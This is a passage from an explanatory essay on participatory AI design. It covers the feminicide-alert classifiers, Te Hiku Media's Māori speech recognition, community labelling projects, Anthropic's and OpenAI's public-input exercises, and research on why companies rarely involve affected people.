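The last step matters because the groups define feminicide differently. A group in Colombia has categories that groups elsewhere may not need, such as violence against migrants and violence linked to the drug trade. The classifier only suggests articles, so each group can apply its own definition when it reads them.

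To train the classifier, one partner supplied a search query, then worked with the researchers to label articles as relevant or irrelevant. Other groups sent more examples. The standard English and Spanish models were each trained on only about 400 labelled articles.

The team first tried naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For the pilot it switched to logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the text into a score, z, and converts that into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On 74 articles held back for testing, the model was right 81 per cent of the time, with about 14 mistakes and a usual margin of error of about 9 points. It caught 93 per cent of the relevant articles. This balance of errors suits the task because a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while overlooking a relevant article could mean missing a death.

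### Whom the alerts helped

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Four of them, three in Latin America and one in the United States, were tracking all feminicides in their areas. They found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed, and said the tool saved them time.

The other three groups, all in the United States, were tracking killings of Black women, killings of Black women by police, and missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. Some weeks they got no useful articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the tool slowed them down. Each week, the researchers asked the groups to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the tools had made the work easier or less taxing. The four general groups averaged 3.86, while the other three averaged 2.83, 2.75 and 2.55. The lowest average came from the group tracking cases of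 Indigenous women and girls.

A tool that a *Data Feminism* co-author had designed with activists worked worst for the activists counting Black and Indigenous women. Dogan concludes that participation can't fully prevent such failures. Too few of the training articles may have been about these women, and the search query may have missed other articles. Journalists also write about Black and Indigenous victims differently, or not at all. Bhargava and colleagues add that articles often leave out a victim's race and misgender trans victims, so the classifier had little information to use. Many Black and Indigenous news outlets publish on Facebook, by text message or as PDFs, which the system couldn't search.

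The researchers responded by building new datasets and models with some of these groups. For police killings, they trained one model on all the articles to recognise police violence, and a second only on articles about police violence to pick out the feminicides. Combining the two gave a much higher share of relevant results in early trials, though Bhargava and colleagues give no figure. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team collected and labelled new articles where the models were weak. This also reopened the question of whom the term "feminicide" includes.

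This is a good example of participation changing a project, because accuracy on the original test set would not have revealed the problem. But it put a greater burden on the groups the tool had failed. They had filled in the same weekly surveys as everyone else and read a larger number of useless alerts, and two of them then spent extra time helping to fix the tool.

For the general groups, the classifier filtered out most articles. The search for Women Count USA, which records killings of women and girls across the United States, matched roughly 15,000 articles a day, and the classifier kept about 140 of them (0.94 per cent). For Mumalá, a group in Argentina, it kept about 70 of about 800 (9 per cent). Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported finding 38 cases in one week, including some from sources she had never seen before.

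### Why people still read every case

The tools are meant to "reduce, not replace" the activists' labour, according to *Data activism against feminicide* (Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio, 2023), although the activists could have asked for a system that filled in their databases automatically.

Some of the reasons are practical. An article may blame the victim, get her name wrong or describe a killing without suggesting that gender played a part, so activists have to infer what it doesn't say. A newer language model could probably extract names and dates better than a classifier from 2021, but it couldn't reliably supply facts that the journalist left out.

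Activists also have reasons to reject full automation that would apply even if the classifier were perfect. D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022), in *Feminicide and counterdata production*, studied ten projects in six countries and found that the activists' approach to data centred on care, memory and justice. One activist called her database a sacred space. According to *The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy*, a student blog at Malmö University, many activists reject full automation because they review each case as an act of mourning.

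This choice means that the activists keep reading about violent deaths, often without pay, and everyone D'Ignazio's team interviewed described the emotional burden. A group that only wanted a rough national total might reasonably accept more automation. But an engineer who saw the task only as data entry would probably have tried to remove the part of the work that many activists most wanted to keep.

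### Keeping the alerts running

By 2022 the researchers had helped 26 groups set up the alerts, and in 2024 D'Ignazio said about 40 groups were active. The project's entry on the prize site of Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation, describes later design work with five Brazilian groups and plans for a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya. A related project, Northeastern University's *Counterdata Network*, uses the same approach to track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalisation of pregnancy.

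The activists own their databases, and Data Against Feminicide does not collect or combine them. But the alerts run on servers that belong to researchers at MIT and Northeastern University, so the activists can't keep the service going if the universities close it. In late 2021 and early 2022, the alerts stopped for more than three months because of a fault at Media Cloud, the news archive that supplies many of the articles, and many groups gradually stopped using the system.

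The tools are free to use. The US National Science Foundation, two universities and the Latin American Initiative for Open Data have supported the project, so it depends on grants and academic careers. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled who should own and govern the system in the long run. The design work looks like partnership on Arnstein's ladder, but the groups have much less power over the infrastructure.

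### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of the infrastructure as well. It belongs to five local iwi (tribes) and holds decades of recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. It wanted to transcribe the recordings so that learners could use them, and decided to build its own speech recognition system.

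In 2018 Te Hiku asked the public for recordings. In ten days about 2,500 people read out some 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech with matching text. Each person contributed about seven minutes on average, much less than the feminicide project asked of its partners. The first model was about 86 per cent accurate. In 2024 Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku was using by then, reported accuracy of 92 per cent for te reo and 82 per cent for speech that mixes it with English. The tests may have differed, so the increase from 86 to 92 per cent is only a rough measure of progress.

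Te Hiku sees itself as the guardian of the recordings, and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the data must ask permission, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass any benefits back to Māori. An ordinary open licence would let any company use the recordings for free. Te Hiku feared that large foreign firms, which have far more computing power, would gain the most and sell the language back to its speakers.

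Community ownership gave Te Hiku control of its own model, but the licence can protect only the data that Te Hiku holds and cannot stop others from training models on other Māori audio. When OpenAI released its Whisper speech recogniser in 2022, it listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio among the training data, over four times as much as the 2018 campaign had collected. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had not asked Māori for permission.

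Te Hiku also had advantages that most communities lack. It already had an audience that trusted it, an archive and technical staff, and in 2019 it won a government grant of about NZ$13 million over seven years. The grant has kept the work going much longer than a typical research project, but the original funding was due to end at about the time of writing, in 2026. Te Hiku answers to five northern iwi, while people all over New Zealand speak te reo, so it is still unclear who may decide for the language as a whole.

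### Labelling and testing with communities

Data Against Feminicide has since turned to newspaper coverage of these killings. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops and labelling sessions held from December 2024 to October 2025, in which 79 people from 35 countries took part. Participants marked harmful practices in news articles, such as blaming the victim, and good ones, such as giving a helpline number.

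The researchers drafted a list of labels from existing guidelines, and 50 people tried it out at a first workshop in three languages. The participants wanted to label photographs as well as text, and they added a label for grammar that hides the killer's responsibility, which is common in Spanish-language reports. They also found problems with the translation, including the English example "passionate outburst", which had become *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants disagreed about whether reports should give the exact place of a killing.

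Gao and colleagues therefore held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people, and in English, with 14. They aimed for a "tactical consensus", which seems to mean enough agreement to continue without pretending that everyone agrees. A company that wants one set of labels for the whole world would have to overrule some of the participants.

Participants in the later workshops got $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour session, or $100 if they also led a discussion. Afterwards, 28 people kept labelling articles on their own, averaging 15.5 each. They received $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled more than a few. Someone who labelled 60 articles, the most anyone did, would have earned at most $190, or about $3 for each account of a violent death. The researchers also set up a group chat and weekly meetings so that people didn't have to do the labelling alone. The project produced a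 dataset and ideas for tools, but the team left open whether AI should play any part in improving news coverage.

Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, applied a similar approach to testing language models. They interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice across the United States, then held a design session with six of them. Both kinds of justice try to repair harm instead of punishing whoever caused it. The practitioners mostly wanted help with paperwork, record-keeping and preparation, and with producing the statistics that funders ask for.

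The researchers drew six principles from the interviews and turned them into 12 questions about a model's output. One is whether the output avoids words such as "punishment" and "should". Another is whether it identifies when courts or university offices would make the harm worse. The researchers planned to give each model every prompt ten times, and have annotators compare pairs of answers and rate each answer on the practitioners' values.

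Ordinary tests of language models are unlikely to cover these points, so the questions are a useful contribution. But a model could easily pass some of them without following the principle behind them, because it can pressure people without using the word "should". The team had not yet tested any models when it published the paper, and the ones it planned to use, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Three foundations paid for the work.

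### An assistant for groups without legal status

In *AMINA*, Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026) used Design Justice to develop an AI assistant for charities run by Iranian immigrants in North America and Europe. They interviewed 27 people from 17 groups, held one two-hour design session, then asked seven people to try a clickable prototype. The participants wanted help with everyday tasks and with answering false claims about their groups. They also wanted the assistant to recognise groups that had never registered as charities.

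Only five of the 17 groups had formal charitable status. One participant gave up on registering after a lawyer warned her that the requirements became stricter once "Iran" appeared on the file. Another group lost access to its PayPal account because donors had mentioned Iran in their comments. It then spent five years on an application that was still incomplete when the researchers interviewed its manager.

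The interviews explain these groups' difficulties well, but they suggest that software can solve only a small part of them. An AI assistant could remind a volunteer to send donors a report, but it couldn't make PayPal restore an account. A directory that makes unregistered groups easier for donors to find may also expose them to surveillance. The study's questions assumed that AI would be part of the response, which made it harder for participants to choose something else, such as legal help.

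The participants were unpaid, and the first round of interviews took 38.5 hours of their time. The seven who tried the prototype saw ways it could reduce the burden of reporting, but trying a mock-up can't show whether it would save a volunteer time over a year. Mokhberi has worked with more than 20 charities, which probably made people more willing to talk to her. She also recruited through her own Instagram and Telegram channels, so the sample may leave out groups that distrust researchers or AI.

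### What community organisations give and get

Researchers usually write the accounts of their own projects, and have some reason to describe them favourably. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) instead asked the community organisations, interviewing 16 people who had worked on 14 "AI for social good" projects in areas such as farming, health and humanitarian aid. The organisations were charities, international bodies and government services, and their technical partners came from universities, fellowship programmes and companies.

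Only two of the 14 projects had been deployed, although many interviewees had expected a working product. Some projects were still running, so the final number could be higher. The organisations contributed ideas and a lot of labour, but the goals of funders and technical teams often took priority. If nobody uses a model, the technical team can still publish a paper about it, but a charity that spent months on the project may be left with nothing it can use.

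Even so, the interviewees often still believed in the projects and valued the smaller results they did get. Lin and colleagues link this to widespread optimism about AI and the influence of funders. An organisation that needs its next grant may find it hard to say the last one was wasted, so satisfaction surveys could make such partnerships look better than they are.

The interviewees wanted to be involved before anyone chose the project, to share leadership throughout, and to have training for the system's users. Sharing leadership takes staff time, so a funder who asks for it without paying for that time would add to the burden.

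### Who had control, and did it improve the results?

The projects differ most in who holds the result and whether it is in use:

| Project | Who chose the problem | Who holds the result | Who paid | State at the last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminicide alerts | Activists chose the problem, and researchers proposed machine learning | Activists hold their databases, and universities run the alerts | Public, university and non-profit funders | In use by about 40 groups in 2024 |
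| Te Hiku | Te Hiku | Te Hiku, as guardian | Mainly the New Zealand government | In use in 2024 |
| News labelling | Researchers, some of them activists | The research team manages the dataset | The research team paid participants | Dataset, but no tool |
| Restorative-justice tests | Researchers, with practitioners choosing the tasks | The research team | Three foundations | Test questions, but no results |
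| AMINA | Researchers, with participants choosing features | The research team | Participants gave their time unpaid | Prototype |

Only Te Hiku clearly had the power to stop its whole project. In the other four projects, participants could leave, but the researchers could have carried on with other people. The activists, practitioners and volunteers all still changed what the researchers built or planned to build, but their influence depended on the researchers' goodwill.

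The two projects in regular use grew out of work that people were already doing. The activists were counting deaths before anyone offered them a classifier, and Te Hiku already had recordings to transcribe. This fits the Design Justice principle of looking first for what already works in a community, but two successes are too few to establish a pattern. These two projects are also older than the other three, which may still produce something.

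These cases are good evidence that communities can help to define a task, label data and find faults in a model, but much weaker evidence that participation leads to better outcomes. The feminicide researchers could have tested the alerts by choosing at random which groups got them first, then comparing how many cases each group found per hour of work. That would have shown only whether the alerts help. To test the effect of participation, they would also have needed to compare their system with one built by engineers who had read the same guidelines but never met the activists.

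The activists' complaints led to better training data, which improved the models for Black and Indigenous women, but a careful engineer who tested the classifier separately on each group of victims might have found the same fault without their help. Participation probably mattered more in the decision to leave the final judgement to people, because an engineer could not have learned from accuracy scores that some activists regard reading as a form of mourning.

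It's also unclear how much of this would apply to a large company. The researchers worked for years with a few dozen groups that shared a purpose, and none of them had to profit from the alerts.

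## How much power do people get when companies and governments consult them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave. The participants voted on statements or ranked answers online, whereas the feminicide activists spent years working with the researchers who built their alerts. A company could call either one participation, so several groups of researchers have proposed ways to assess how much say people get.

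### How to judge participation

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes any labour that improves a system, such as classifying photos to get past a reCAPTCHA, and people often do it without pay or acknowledgement. In consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits everyone involved, and Sloane and colleagues include both *Data Feminism* and *Design Justice* in this category.

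They warn AI researchers against participation washing, which means presenting consultation as shared power when participants couldn't change the outcome. For example, some cities require workshops with residents before they approve a project, but the experts who run the workshops may ignore what residents say.

Sloane and colleagues argue that participation is no "design fix" for machine learning, largely because of its cost. Machine learning is profitable partly because a company can build a system in one place and sell it in many others at little extra cost. Participation doesn't get cheaper as a company expands, because people in each place have different needs. If working properly with tenants in one city costs $50,000, doing so in 200 cities costs about $10 million. A company therefore has reason to consult people while it develops a product and to stop once it expands, even though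 the product reaches most of the people it affects after that point. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a commercial AI product can be genuinely just, but they still recommend asking for consent, paying people for their work and budgeting for long partnerships. Their argument about incentives is convincing, but they don't measure how often companies stop consulting people as they expand.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) classifies participatory AI projects by their purpose. Some use participation to improve an algorithm. One team hired young people who had been in gangs to interpret Twitter posts that outsiders might misread. Others use it to improve the design process, through focus groups or user studies, while the company keeps control of the goals. In collective exploration, which is rare in AI, a community starts from its own needs and can drop the product.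 The paper's example is Te Hiku's work on the Māori language.

Participation can have a modest purpose without being dishonest. A company can pay people to label data and call it labelling, but describing the labellers as partners is participation washing. Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, quote a French poster from May 1968: "I participate, you participate, he participates, we participate, you participate … they profit". They offer 17 questions to help distinguish participation washing from honest participation. The questions include whether participants can question the product's existence, what they will own, and whether they can refuse to take part without harming themselves or their community.

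In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) studied what participation usually involves by reviewing 80 published projects that had used participatory methods to design AI. They asked four questions about each project and placed the answers on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the project.

| Question | What the 80 projects did |
|---|---|
| Why involve people? | All 80 wanted to improve the user experience, and 52 wanted the AI to fit people's preferences and values. Only 8 involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose. |
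| What is on the table? | All 80 let people influence the user interface, and 8 let them influence the model itself. None let them rule out AI. |
| Who takes part? | Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Only 3 projects involved community members from start to finish. |
| What form does it take? | In 68 projects, people gave their preferences or values, for example in surveys and interviews. In 57 of those, they did so only once. |

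Most of the projects were consultations. The review found no project in which participants could rule out AI, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because the review covered only papers about designing AI. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably never have written such a paper. The other counts don't have this problem. Nine out of ten teams didn't let people influence the model as well as the interface, though they could easily have done so.

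When a company runs its own consultation, it helps to ask who set the agenda, who took part, what participants had the power to change and what did change. A change doesn't necessarily show that participants had power, because the company may have adopted a suggestion it was free to ignore.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI. In the version used in 2023, Anthropic's staff put together a list of principles, known as the constitution. A grader model compared two possible answers to a prompt and picked the one that fitted a principle better, and Claude learned from these choices. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that control over the list gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional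 AI*, written principles also make public input easier, because people can understand the rules and suggest their own. The two organisations tried this together in 2023.

The organisers set the agenda by asking people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and supplying 21 example statements. Participants voted on statements through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after voting on 30.

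*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) involved 1,002 US adults. The organisers balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who hadn't recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this filter had produced confused, off-topic suggestions.

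Huang and colleagues thought the filter would do little harm because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. The filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so it probably excluded more than the other 42 per cent. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the sample "roughly representative" of US adults, but a more accurate description would be adults who were already talking about AI. The sample left out people who had never discussed AI, even though their landlords or employers might use it.

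Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project kept 275 and removed the rest, including duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

To choose among these, the organisers used Polis to sort participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, with about two-thirds of people in group A and one-third in group B. They then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

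score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B agree with a statement. About 76 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.38, because the two groups' rates of agreement are multiplied. The cut-off turned out to be about 0.72, which a statement reaches if 85 per cent of each group agrees. Statements that put the common good above individual rights, or individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the groups did not agree on them.

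The organisers kept the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas to match the number of separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, partly because they were unsure whether training would work with a list of a very different length.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because group B could block a statement that most participants liked. But the scoring protects a minority only if its members are numerous enough, and vote alike often enough, to form their own group. Suppose 20 disabled people in group B all rejected a statement that everyone else in the group accepted. Agreement in group B would fall only to about 95 per cent, and the statement could easily pass.

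### What the public changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. One constitution came from the public and the other from the company, and about half of their ideas overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and maths. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. Anthropic called this difference "clear but small". Human raters found the two models about equally helpful, but slightly preferred the company's version on harmlessness. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means raters would prefer the company's version in about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this gap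 as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

The researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion polls with Americans' answers. Surprisingly, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may therefore want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves, and a developer can't learn what they want from it just by copying their views.

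None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The organisers also trained both models on the same prompts. Anthropic said this was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have applied to those prompts.

The exercise had much less effect on the product. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company added one principle from the exercise to the constitution for its 2024 models, telling Claude to be understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were unchanged from May 2023. The public had supplied 95 ideas, roughly half of them new to Anthropic, and the company decided which to use.

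In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution (Fortune, 2026), which explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways instead of listing separate principles. Anthropic says it asked for feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and expects to consult more specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. Its announcement mentions no public vote, perhaps because people can vote on a list of short rules much more easily than on a long argument. But the 2023 participants had no right to be consulted when the company replaced the document they had helped to change.

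### OpenAI's grants and survey

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied and that a committee of employees and outside experts chose the winners. The teams designed their own methods, so they had more control over the agenda than the participants in Anthropic's exercise. But OpenAI remained free to decide what to do with the prototypes and findings they produced.

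Many teams found that people's views on AI changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single survey may not capture settled opinions. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. Most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor access to technology. A team from the news organisation Rappler held focus groups in the Philippines and found that speech recognition tools transcribed Tagalog and other local languages poorly.

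One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for rules that opposing groups could accept. All of its guidelines, even those on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But every session included a few people who felt strongly that an AI should never refuse certain questions, and they strongly disagreed with the results of majority voting.

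OpenAI then set up a team to bring public input into its own models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The survey included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom were in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated four possible answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices, but didn't review the Spec itself.

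OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, ranking them at random would already produce 50 per cent agreement. OpenAI notes that the model had also learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that data rather than from the Spec. The figure also covers only the situations that OpenAI chose to ask about.

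Where people disagreed with the Spec, researchers and AI models drafted possible changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company didn't check the final proposals with participants, so it can't be sure it understood their views. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI adopted a clarification on political content but turned down proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica.

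OpenAI had a decent reason to be cautious. Participants ranked the answers to each prompt in isolation and may not have considered wider risks, such as someone using the model to send tailored political messages to millions of voters. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way. It could have explained these risks, let participants discuss them and then asked again. In its post, OpenAI accepts that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input. It also says that collective alignment is one of the forms of public feedback it is investing in.

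Both companies' surveys count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because people gave their views with no assurance that anyone would act on them. Groves and colleagues similarly concluded that participation in commercial AI labs gives participants no decision-making power. The more serious charge of participation washing seems mostly unfair here, because Anthropic published a long list of its own judgement calls and OpenAI said openly that its internal reviewers had the final say. Anthropic's statement that members of the public had "collectively directed the behavior" of a language model is accurate for the experimental model, but it would be participation washing if the company said the same of Claude.

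### A representative sample or the people most affected?

Anthropic considered finding participants through groups such as Black in AI, LatinX in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but decided that a representative sample of Americans was a more manageable first step. *Data Feminism* and *Design Justice* would both start with the people who are harmed most, partly because they are likely to notice faults that others miss and partly because they have to live with the results.

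If one person in a thousand belongs to a group, a random sample of 1,000 people will include one member on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of including none. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population will have about ten members in the sample, too few to affect the vote much. Costanza-Chock's objection to A/B tests, that the average result can be good even when a small group does badly, also applies here.

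Teams also tend to recruit whoever is easiest to find. A researcher on a social-welfare project told Delgado and colleagues that the team had started with people it could easily contact and left out the people it most wanted to benefit.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a Montréal project that went to community groups first, working with 30 organisations over two years on an AI model that generates pictures of public spaces. The communities came up with 634 concepts, which the team reduced to six criteria for a good public space. The team then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used them to retrain the model. Anthropic's participants could also propose their own ideas, but they had no comparable chance to develop them over time.

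Residents then compared the retrained model with the original. They preferred the retrained model in 700 of 2,100 comparisons, preferred the original in 300 and were neutral in 1,100. When they had a preference, they chose the retrained model 70 per cent of the time, but they chose it in only a third of all comparisons. Mushkani argues that a city should treat the neutral answers as a reason for further discussion rather than force them into a single score. The result also suggests that long, careful participation may improve a model only modestly.

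Residents also wanted different things. In related studies of street images, they agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion reduced their disagreement on some criteria but did not eliminate it.

The democratic case for the representative sample is strong. A general-purpose chatbot affects a large share of the population, and those people have a claim to a say in its rules. Random selection also makes it harder for organisers to pick people who will agree with them. This is a risk when project leaders choose the participants, as they did in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. In practice, the survey firm's panel and the organisers' filters weaken this protection.

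Fair selection can also make people more willing to accept a result they dislike. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow principles widely regarded as fair, chosen through a process that gives no one an arbitrary advantage. People who have suffered from a system may know its faults especially well, but that doesn't give them special authority over every moral question. Many people would reasonably object, for example, if a company let a few advocacy groups decide how a chatbot discusses abortion, however badly society had treated the groups' members.

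The people most affected can also be hard to identify. Recruiting through groups like Black in AI might have improved Anthropic's exercise. It would have made the sample more diverse, but it would not necessarily have included the people at greatest risk. A machine-learning researcher, for example, may know little about life as a tenant whom screening software keeps rejecting.

The disability principle in Claude's constitution is some evidence that a representative sample of people can look after a minority's interests. Most of the people who voted for it were presumably not disabled, yet it is the only principle from the exercise that Anthropic says it added to Claude. But the principle gives little detail about what accessibility requires, which non-disabled people often misjudge, as the research on disability simulations found. The bias test measured stereotypes, not whether disabled people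 could use the model, which disabled users would have been better able to judge.

The people most affected are therefore better placed to find faults and decide which questions to ask, while a representative sample is better for deciding trade-offs that affect everyone. Anthropic could have asked disabled people to write some of the example statements and test the finished model, and still put the principles to a general vote.

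Combining them doesn't settle what to do when the majority accepts a harm that the affected group rejects. The two books would side with the affected group, which seems right when the harm is serious. For example, a majority vote shouldn't be enough to approve a change that saves most users a few seconds but stops blind people from using a service at all. But if every affected group could veto changes over smaller harms too, they could block almost any change.

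### Can consultation replace democratic decisions?

A better sample or a fairer vote would not give participants authority over a company. Birhane and colleagues point out that citizens in a democracy are rights-holders, and decision-makers have to answer to them. A company chooses its participants and can stop consulting them at any time. Birhane and colleagues therefore argue that private exercises can't stand in for democratic politics, especially on matters such as law enforcement, where the state can use force. OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it launched its grants, which it described as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

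Governments can also use participation to make their decisions look more legitimate than they are. Birhane and colleagues cite British rule in Africa in the 1920s, when officials governed through local chiefs. This made colonial rule look participatory, although the people under it had to obey the empire's rules. Even a well-meaning agency may be unable to give the people most affected a say. A researcher who had worked on social welfare told Delgado and colleagues that children had a stake in the system, but the law didn't let them make decisions.

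Unlike a company, a government can make participation a legal right. Mushkani proposes that cities recognise a "right to AI" in public spaces. Residents would have the right to know when a system is in use, take part in decisions about it, challenge it and seek a remedy. Contracts with suppliers would give the city access for audits and set an end date, after which the city would have to decide again whether to use the system.

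The contract's end date matters most for residents' power. Participants in the companies' surveys could comment on a model but not withdraw it. When a contract expires, the supplier has to win approval again, and residents who object can press their elected council to refuse. But this works only if the city can manage without the system. If the city has dismissed the staff who used to do the job, the council may feel it has to renew the contract whatever residents say.

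## Why is participation rarely routine inside companies?

Companies have no elected council that residents can lobby, so outsiders usually depend on an employee who wants to hear from them and can persuade a manager to fund their participation. Several research teams have interviewed such employees and found that most liked the idea of participation but couldn't fit it into the way their companies set deadlines, measured results and divided responsibility.

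### What staff at AI labs told researchers

Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 12 people specifically about participation. The institute is a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. Nine of the interviewees worked at AI companies, from start-ups to very large firms. The other three were outside experts, two at universities and one at a non-profit.

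The interviewees approved of participation. Some thought companies had a duty to involve people, and some thought it was good for business, because products that meet people's needs sell better. But when asked which methods they had used, they mostly described methods they had heard of or projects elsewhere. They mentioned consultation most often, generally with subject experts rather than members of the public.

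One barrier was the upfront investment, which is hard to justify when nobody can put a figure on the return. An interviewee said that for real participation "you actually have to invest before you need something from people". Another wanted more participation but gave priority to making language models truthful. Many staff also had no background in social science and had never worked with community groups.

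Running participation was also nobody's specific job, so it tended to start when a team hit a design problem. Overworked staff had no time to find colleagues who had tried it before.

Many interviewees worried about exploiting people, and felt they lacked the time and money to do deeper participatory work well. They had reason to worry, since one recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

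Companies also had little reason to be open about what they tried, because publishing a method might give competitors something valuable or attract bad publicity.

The last barrier was the lack of a clear context of use. A product team can show people a particular product and get focused answers. One interviewee had instead brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, and said the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result.

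Groves and colleagues interviewed only 12 people, many of whom already cared about the subject or knew the researchers. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations, and 12 people refused outright, a couple because of burnout. Even interested staff could describe so little participation that the researchers infer it is rare. The inference is reasonable, but confidentiality may also have kept people quiet, and three interviewees wouldn't let the paper quote them. The interviews are about four years old and predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's public consultations.

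### What newer studies found

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. They asked each person about one specific system that person had worked on, which makes it harder to describe good intentions rather than what was actually done.

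Typical end users had taken part in 58 per cent of cases. Of the respondents, 32 per cent said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11 per cent had involved them. Similarly, 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved members of the public. Teams seemed no more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. This last result is weak, because 4 per cent of 130 respondents is only about five, too few for a comparison to show much.

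Kallina and colleagues also read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, including governments, UN bodies and charities. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving people partly to shift decision-making power. Only 11 per cent of the practitioners gave this kind of reason. As a group, the practitioners mostly wanted to understand what users needed or to make the product easier to use.

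Involvement also came late. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42 per cent) and testing how easy a product was to use (41 per cent). Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement happened in the later stages. None had worked out a system's purpose together with the people who would use it or be affected by it, and in nearly every case senior managers or a customer's managers had set it.

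Three-quarters of the respondents came from an online panel that pays people to take part in research, and the sample was mostly male and British. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who were already interested in it. The true figures for the industry may therefore be lower.

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, in which Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that before about 2022, developers often tested for unfairness only after a scandal or because one employee insisted. Since 2023, studies have more often described regular testing, dedicated staff and end users who help look for faults. But companies still tend to hear from users indirectly, through in-house user researchers, and after a team has settled the main features.

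More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review worked at Microsoft Research, so this is unlikely to be just the view of hostile outsiders. But only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. The rest mostly record what employees say about their workplaces, which is good evidence of what frustrates them but weaker evidence of what would change if a company altered its deadlines or targets.

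### How a release date shuts people out

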